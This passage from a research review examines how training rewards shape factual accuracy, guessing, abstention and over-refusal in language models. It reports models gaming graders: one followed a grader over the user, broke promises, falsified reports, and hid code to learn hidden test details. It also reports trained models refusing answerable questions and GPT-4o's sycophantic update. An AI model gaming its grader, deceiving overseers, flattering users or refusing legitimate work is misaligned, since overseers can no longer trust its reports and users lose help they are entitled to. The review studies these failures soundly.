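The rewards described so far score only the final answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues proposed calibration-aware generation in *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026). It teaches a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then answer from the reliable steps. The method uses ordinary training on examples instead of reinforcement learning, but a factuality metric still determines what the model learns.

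To make the training examples, the researchers had a model reason and answer as usual. VeriScore then checked the claims in each step, and a step counted as reliable if the share of supported claims reached a threshold. Thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best results. GPT-5 rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps, which raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 examples. The model then learned to produce the reasoning, the reliability labels and the revised answer. Smaller models were trained further, with token-by-token guidance from a larger model trained in the same way.

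Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

For Qwen3-8B, the first stage of training raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. The full method made the final answers 63% shorter. Recall fell so little partly because VeriScore caps it. Once an answer contains the expected number of supported claims, removing any extra ones doesn't lower recall, even if a reader wanted those details.

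Luo and colleagues also trained models with Meta's reward and with Binary RAR, and neither did nearly as well as in its original paper. On Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's reward changed precision only from 62.9% to 63.0%, and Binary RAR lowered it to 62.6%. Recall rose from 67.7% to about 81% with both. For the same model and five question sets, the precision figures in Meta's paper average 42.0% before training and 65.8% afterwards. The two papers' results therefore differ by about 21 points even before training.

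Different checkers probably explain much of that gap, since Luo's group used GPT-5 to extract and verify claims and Meta used smaller models. The failure to reproduce the improvement is harder to explain. Luo's group was testing competitors to its own method and may have tuned them less carefully, or Meta's policy may have learned to satisfy checks that GPT-5 applies differently. Ruling out either explanation would require human ratings of both sets of answers.

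### Rubrics for coverage

A count of supported claims does not show whether an answer includes the important ones. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) addressed this with a *rubric* for each question, a list of points a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric, and a third model merged the two. Unlike KLCF's checklists, these rubrics can include facts that the trained model has never produced.

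Each point is either required or optional, and optional points count only if the answer covers all the required ones. If there are five required and four optional points, an answer that covers four of the required points scores 0.64, no matter how many optional ones it includes. An answer that covers all five required points and two optional ones scores 0.9.

The researchers compared five rewards. *Support* is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. *Preference* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The second reward in the table adapts Meta's, replacing precision with all-or-nothing support. Results are for Qwen3-4B. The last column gives wins against a fixed model in creative writing, which was not part of the training.

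| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Claims | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail, preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support, rubric | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Support, rubric, preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

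Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage by more than a quarter. In early runs with a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Even with this penalty, rewarding support alone cut that model's coverage from 36.4% to 16.3%. In both models, using the rubric alone as the reward increased coverage but led to far fewer fully supported answers.

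Wang and colleagues recommend combining all three signals, with weights of 0.5 for support, 0.4 for the rubric and 0.1 for preference. This was the only reward that improved both original models on every measure except the number of claims, which fell slightly for the DeepSeek model. Support rose modestly for Qwen, by about six points.

That average also hides a failure on the kind of question this research is meant to address. Two of the four tests supplied a document with the question. On biographies written without one, about 10% of the original Qwen model's answers were fully supported, and none were after training with the combined reward. The researchers attribute the poor results on this test to the model's lack of knowledge about the people, but the reward may also have contributed. An answer loses the whole 0.5 for its first unsupported sentence and nothing for any later ones, so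 a model that is unlikely to write a fully supported biography can raise its reward only by covering more points, whether or not it gets the details right.

### Who checked the answers

None of the five papers reports human ratings of the trained models' answers. They all rely on automatic checks, some of which closely resemble the signal used in training.

| Method | Factual signal in training | Factual check afterwards |
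|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward | VeriScore, run with Llama 3.3 | VeriScore, run with its original models |
| Binary RAR | Qwen3-32B, comparing whole answers with web pages | GPT-4.1 models, checking single claims |
| KLCF | Reward model trained on labels from Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Calibration-aware generation | VeriScore labels and answers revised by GPT-5 | VeriScore, run with GPT-5 |
| Rubrics | LLM judge | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS, with the same judging prompt |

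Binary RAR had the most independent evaluation, because both the model and the procedure differed from those used in training. The evaluation was more similar to the rival VeriScore reward than to Binary RAR's own reward, but Binary RAR still did better on it. Meta's researchers evaluated with different models but used the same procedure as in training. This guards against a policy that exploits one model's errors, but not against weaknesses in VeriScore itself, such as the fact that it doesn't measure relevance. KLCF's results on factual accuracy call for more caution, because the model that scored the answers had also labelled the claims used to build the reward.

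The judges of overall quality were more independent. GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 compared the answers in four of the papers, and neither model had supplied the reward. These judges detected the padding in Meta's experiment and the omissions in Baidu's. But they did not look up claims, so their preferences are weak evidence about accuracy. They may also favour longer answers.

Chen and colleagues at Meta say that human checking was too expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers each from the original and trained models would cost $1,600. Their training run used 72 H100 processors.

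## Training experiments that reward correct short answers

When a question asks for a name, a year or a number, the reward can be 1 if the answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. This *exact-match* reward is far more precise than the metrics for summaries and long answers, and a model can't raise it with padding. But a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so training favours guessing.

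### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right about the year a bridge opened. Under exact match, a guess scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, the guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and "I don't know" is better. With that penalty, guessing is better only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

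More generally, let $c$ be the chance of being right, $p$ the penalty for an error and $a$ the reward for abstaining. A guess earns $c - p(1-c)$ on average, which is more than $a$ when

$$c > \frac{a+p}{1+p}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $p$ points and abstaining earns nothing, answering beats abstaining on average only when the probability of being right exceeds $p/(1+p)$. A penalty of 3 sets this threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

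With GRPO, this arithmetic affects what the model learns. Suppose that one of the model's five answers to the bridge question is right, three are wrong and one is "I don't know". The advantages here are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (one) | 1 | +0.8 | 1 | +1.4 |
| Wrong (three) | 0 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.6 |
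| "I don't know" (one) | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |

Under exact match, admitting ignorance and answering wrongly both earn zero, so training discourages them equally. If none of the five answers in a group is right, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes from questions the model sometimes gets right, but the habit of answering anyway can carry over to questions that nobody could answer.

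### The argument about benchmarks

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that the same incentive helps explain why *hallucinations*, plausible false statements, survive the later stages of training. They proved that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge whose instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive can affect a model even if it is trained with a different reward.

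Their remedy is to add penalties to existing benchmarks and state them in each question. A later version of the paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls these "open rubrics" and tests the idea on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had four models, including GPT-5, answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% to 14% of questions, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the more reliable version would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard. When the question stated the scoring rule, the same method raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. This included a penalty of zero, where the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

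The proof shows that an incentive exists, but not how much it contributes to hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis does not empirically separate the effect of the incentive from that of a lack of knowledge. Changing benchmarks may also have little direct effect on training because, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes, it changes the training signal only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

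There is also no single correct penalty for a wrong answer, because some errors do more harm than others. Misstating the capacity of a lift, for example, does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty partly to avoid having to decide which one is correct. They concede that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and that classing responses only as right, wrong or abstaining leaves out hedged answers.

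### Refusing unanswerable questions

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how rewarding correct answers affects refusals. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They tested the models on questions with no answer, such as problems with an essential number removed.

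Refusals of unanswerable questions fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of human-written unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The models were not good at refusing even before training.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only refusals on those. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture. The last column shows accuracy on 40 problems from a 2023 American competition, averaged over eight runs.

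| Model | Unanswerable maths refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Competition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

Accuracy usually fell less on the other four sets of mathematics problems, by at most 5 points. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. With a 50% share, average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The smallest model needed a 30% share to learn to refuse reliably.

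Song and colleagues' results on the factual questions do not establish their conclusion that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would also have scored close to 100%.

The reward also gives a model little reason to refuse answerable problems that it can't solve, because a refusal on those earns zero, just as a wrong answer does. If a problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable, refusing earns 0.1 on average, while attempting it earns 0.9 times the chance of solving it if it is answerable. Attempting the problem is therefore better whenever that chance is above about 11%. The reward mainly teaches a model to spot defective questions, and some of the labels it relies on are wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the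 researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

An exact-match reward also does not depend on how the model reached its answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also scored each sentence of the reasoning. A checking model, HHEM-2.1, compares the sentence with passages from Wikipedia, and the sentence scores 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The average of these scores is added to the 1 or 0 for the final answer. If a model reaches the right answer in four sentences, of which two are supported, one is contradicted and one is "Wait, let me check", the reward is 1 + (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25.

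The method, called FSPO, also changes GRPO's rule that every token in an output gets the same advantage. If an output has a positive advantage, FSPO reverses the advantage's sign for any sentence that the evidence contradicts, so training makes that sentence less likely. It likewise rewards supported sentences in an output that did worse than average.

Li and Ng trained models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require combining several facts. For the mathematics problems, they used only the ordinary answer reward. The table gives results for two of the three models.

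| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before | After | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 38.2% | 58.4% | 26.4% | 41.1% |
| HaluEval-QA (picking the correct answer of two) | 48.0% | 83.0% | 36.7% | 67.1% |
| MATH-500 (accuracy) | 35.7% | 75.5% | 33.1% | 68.3% |

These gains reflect both reinforcement learning in general and the new reward. In a direct comparison using the Qwen model, FSPO did better than plain GRPO on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. It also did better than simply adding the sentence scores to the reward, so changing the advantages sentence by sentence seems to help.

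The HaluEval-QA scores are hard to interpret as a measure of hallucination. Choosing randomly between two answers would score 50%, but Llama scored 36.7% before training. Some of its failures may have been replies that did not clearly choose either answer, and training could have corrected those without making the model more truthful.

Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation of why exact-match rewards increase hallucination. They correctly note that if a model always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero and the gradient vanishes, so the model never learns to stop. They also claim that the gradient's variance is extremely high when right answers are rare, but their formula makes the variance proportional to $c(1-c)$, which approaches zero as $c$ does. The variance is large only relative to the square of the average gradient, which explains slow, noisy learning better than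 it explains false statements.

FSPO gives no credit for admitting ignorance, so even with better reasoning a model still has a reason to guess at the end.

### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty in *TruthRL*. Their reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. They also trained the same models with a two-level reward that gives −1 for abstentions as well as wrong answers. Both versions used GRPO and questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG questions not used in training, when the model could consult retrieved documents.

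| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary training on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the two-level reward gave the most right answers and almost never abstained. The TruthRL model gave about four fewer right answers per hundred questions, but about 20 fewer wrong ones. If abstentions score zero, the TruthRL model scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.18 times the credit for a right one.

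Reducing errors loses more correct answers when the model has no documents and must rely on memory than when it has them. Averaged over four question sets, TruthRL cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's error rate from 61.4% to 12.9%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. The two-level reward raised correct answers to 28.6% and errors to 70.6%.

Wei and colleagues rank the methods by a "truthfulness" score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score is the average of the reward that TruthRL maximises, so it is unsurprising that TruthRL ranks first. The separate figures for right and wrong answers are better evidence of its performance. Two other LLM judges gave results close to those of the main judge.

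### Refusing too often

If a model is rewarded for abstaining, it can earn that reward on any question without knowing anything about it. Wei and colleagues varied this reward while keeping the penalty for errors at 1. The second column follows from the threshold formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
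| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for every right one lost. Raising it further to 0.5 removed fewer wrong answers than right ones. A reward of 0.5 might still suit a medical service, where an error does much more harm than a missing answer.

Over-refusal was far worse with R-Tuning, which trains a model on example answers instead of a reward. The example answer is "I don't know" for every question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training on CRAG, a Llama model abstained on 91.3% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, although the original model solved 83.0% of the full set. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

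Reinforcement learning can also produce blanket refusal. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with several penalties for errors and a reward of 0 for "I don't know". The model got 70.1% of its attempts right at the start, so with a penalty of 2.34, attempting every problem would earn the same average reward as abstaining on every problem. After 100 training steps with penalties below that level, the model abstained on only 1% to 3% of new problems, and it still attempted most of the problems where its chance of success was too low to justify a guess. With a penalty four times the break-even level, it abstained even on problems that it had always solved before. The model seems to have responded more to its average accuracy than to its chances on each problem. It was much smaller than the TruthRL models, which may be why it abstained less selectively.

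Once a model abstains nearly all the time, more training may not correct it. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. In a simplified case, a single parameter $s$ determines the probability $\alpha$ that the model attempts an answer, through the logistic function. If $v$ is the average reward for attempting minus the reward for abstaining, and $s_0$ is the parameter's starting value, the gradient including the KL penalty is

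$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\big[\, v - \beta (s - s_0) \,\big]$$

When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the whole expression is too, so the KL penalty's pull disappears along with the reward signal. At $\alpha = 1\%$, about 92% of groups of eight outputs contain no attempt, so GRPO has nothing to compare.

Several groups have tried adjusting the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that use a search engine. It bases the reward for abstaining on the model's estimated ability on each question, and lowers that reward when the model abstains too often. *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. As in TruthRL, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 50%, but TIAR gives a stronger incentive to guess above that threshold and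 to abstain below it.

### Refusals that depend on an instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi tried a much smaller reward for refusing in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025). For short answers, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected reward than refusing when the model's chance of being right was above 10%. They trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and on mathematics problems, a quarter of which were unanswerable. The training also included long answers, with a separate reward that required every claim to be supported.

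Training cut Qwen3-4B's errors on new TriviaQA questions from 65.9% to 28.9% and raised its correct answers from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, errors fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but correct answers also fell, from an already low 2.7% to 1.8%, as the model had known very few of the answers. After training, it attempted about 15% of the SimpleQA questions and got 12% of those right, just above the accuracy at which guessing earns more reward on average than not answering.

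The models learned to refuse sooner than they learned to answer correctly. MiMo's error rate on TriviaQA dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, but its accuracy hardly changed until the errors had levelled off. Stopping training at that point would produce a model that refuses more often but answers few additional questions correctly.

Refusals also spread to questions that called for long answers. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers to biography questions without an unsupported claim rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. But this measure counts a refusal as correct, and the researchers checked by hand and found that their trained Qwen models refused about 30% of these questions. Refusals could therefore account for much of the improvement.

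In another experiment, Wang and colleagues included the instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts. When they left it out of the test prompts, the model stopped refusing, and its score on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. Open rubrics may have a similar problem, because a model may learn to abstain correctly when the question includes the penalty for an error, but still guess when a user asks the same question without mentioning it.

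## Evidence from released models and developers' reports

Developers of leading AI models rarely publish their rewards in full, so outsiders mostly have to infer them from how the finished models behave. That behaviour can show that a problem from the experiments also occurs in products people use, but it is weak evidence about the problem's cause.

### Reasoning models and long answers

Before training their own model, Chen and colleagues at Meta compared two released reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each with a model of the same size that does not write out long reasoning. The figures are averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer.

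| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise than their counterparts on all six sets. QwQ gave more correct facts than its counterpart, while R1 gave fewer. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers on every set, so a reward based on its preferences would have favoured the less precise model in both pairs.

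Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are less precise because developers train them mainly on mathematics and code, with rewards that ignore factual claims, but they did not test this explanation. Reasoning before answering does not necessarily lower precision, since their own model also reasons and became much more precise when the reward included factuality. But the models in each pair differ in more than the reward. For example, DeepSeek also trained R1 on written examples of reasoning, and V3 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

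### Guessing in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted ignorance. Its test has 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm calls the result the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

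In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, also at maximum effort. Google's models did much better at high effort, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

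These rates leave out the questions a model gets right. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures give the approximate share of all questions each model gets wrong.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
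| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable has the highest hallucination rate in the table but gets fewer questions wrong than Opus, because it gets more of them right. If a right answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, Fable scores higher than Carbon unless the penalty for a wrong answer is almost three points. Opus scores higher than Carbon only if the penalty is below about 0.6 points. The hallucination rate alone therefore does not show which model a user should trust. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates of all, at 8%.

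The rate also doesn't measure guessing directly, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer and a wrong answer may come from a false fact in the model's training data.

### What these comparisons leave open

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy was 5 points below that of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview when the firm first tested it in September. TruthRL, described earlier, also produced somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. Argon's results therefore fit the idea that Google penalised wrong answers in training and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but ordinary training on examples of abstention, or an instruction in the system prompt, could produce the same pattern.

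The rate also depends on the effort setting. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, a difference as large as the one between Carbon and Argon at high effort. Developers also define effort levels differently, so "high" for one model may not match "high" for another.

Artificial Analysis changed the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy. Argon's rate fell from 15% on the old version to 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. The gap between the two models is large on both versions, but a ten-point difference between models could depend on the choice of questions.

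Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because it includes only those the model failed to answer correctly. These are roughly the hardest fifth of the test for Fable and about half of it for Argon. Missing knowledge of an obscure person may be easier for a model to detect than a slightly wrong date, so the mix of questions can affect the rate even if two models are equally inclined to abstain.

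Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of these differences. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's at the same effort setting. But a developer can change the data and other parts of training between versions, as well as the reward. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards, as in the TruthRL experiment.

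### A leaderboard that penalises guessing

Artificial Analysis (2025) justified its test's penalty for wrong answers with the same argument about incentives that Kalai and colleagues had made. The firm now includes the test in its Intelligence Index, which developers often cite. Accuracy on the test makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

This gives developers a reason to reduce guessing, but the formula would make a poor reward because it can lower a model's score for answering correctly instead of abstaining. A model that performs like Fable on 100 questions gets 79 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9. If it improves and answers one of those 9 correctly, its accuracy rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, because fewer questions remain in the denominator, and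 this subtracts 0.14 points.

The flaw has little effect on comparisons of finished models, whose accuracy varies widely, but using the same formula as a reward would teach a strong model to withhold some answers it knows.

### What developers report about their rewards

Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes rewards from both reward models trained on human preferences and language models prompted to grade responses against written criteria. DeepSeek's reward model for general tasks also grades responses against written criteria. The leading developers therefore use the kinds of reward studied in the experiments, but their descriptions are too general to show how much weight they give to factual accuracy.

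On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an unusually specific explanation that May, the company said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

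The added reward came from users' ratings rather than an automatic metric, but the covariance equation describes the same mechanism. Users tend to rate agreeable answers more highly, so training on their ratings makes agreeable answers more common. OpenAI called this a likely contributor, not the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

OpenAI had also missed the problem in its checks before release. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the model. The users' approval was weak evidence of quality because it came from the same kind of judgement as the new reward.

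In later reports, developers more often describe results than rewards. *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of Gemini 4 Carbon, includes Google's statement that Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. It also reports that Carbon attempted to cheat in 0.4% of cases on a benchmark of computer tasks and never succeeded. However, Artificial Analysis found that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon. These findings can both be true, because Google's figure appears among results for coding agents and may concern what the model says about its own work, whereas Artificial Analysis's independent test measures recall of facts. A developer that rewards accuracy in one of these settings cannot assume that accuracy in the other will also improve.

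### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

In most of the experiments described so far, the policy could raise a flawed score without representing how the score worked. A more capable model might also learn that an automatic grader scores its work, and try to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies *reward-seeking* in OpenAI models, meaning that a model follows the grader rather than its developer's intentions. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it produces the same behaviour as following the developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number but metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader instead of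 the user.

To measure the tendency systematically, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers. In one version, the grader prefers programs that build lists with a compact expression called a comprehension, while users prefer a longer construction called a for-loop. The other version swaps the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

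$$R(\text{grader wants them, users do not}) - R(\text{users want them, grader does not})$$

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader more than with users. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise the test and choose the answer it expected the evaluators to like.

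They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The main result comes from tests using three neutral features of programming style and 14 sets of coding tasks. From early to late in the run, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps between the other three changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every preference in the documents.

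The rise was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on two of the other main tests, one with realistic programming exercises and one with moral dilemmas. The researchers do not know why. They examined other explanations for the overall rise, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

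| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest, while the opposite belief made it far more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

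Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The result was less clear for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the measurement.

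The o3 results come from one training run and from checkpoints that OpenAI did not release in that form. The researchers did not compare runs with better and worse rewards, so the results do not show that a weak metric causes reward-seeking. The researchers argue that reward-seeking could develop under almost any reward, because working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well. The tests also involved programming rather than factual consistency.

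Released models sometimes target the grader as well. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", though this is one commentator's impression from using the model and collecting other people's reactions rather than a measurement.

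If a policy can reason about its grader, a metric's rare faults become more dangerous because the policy no longer has to find them by chance. For example, if a consistency metric gives higher scores to sentences copied from the source, a policy that already has this information could exploit it on its first attempt.
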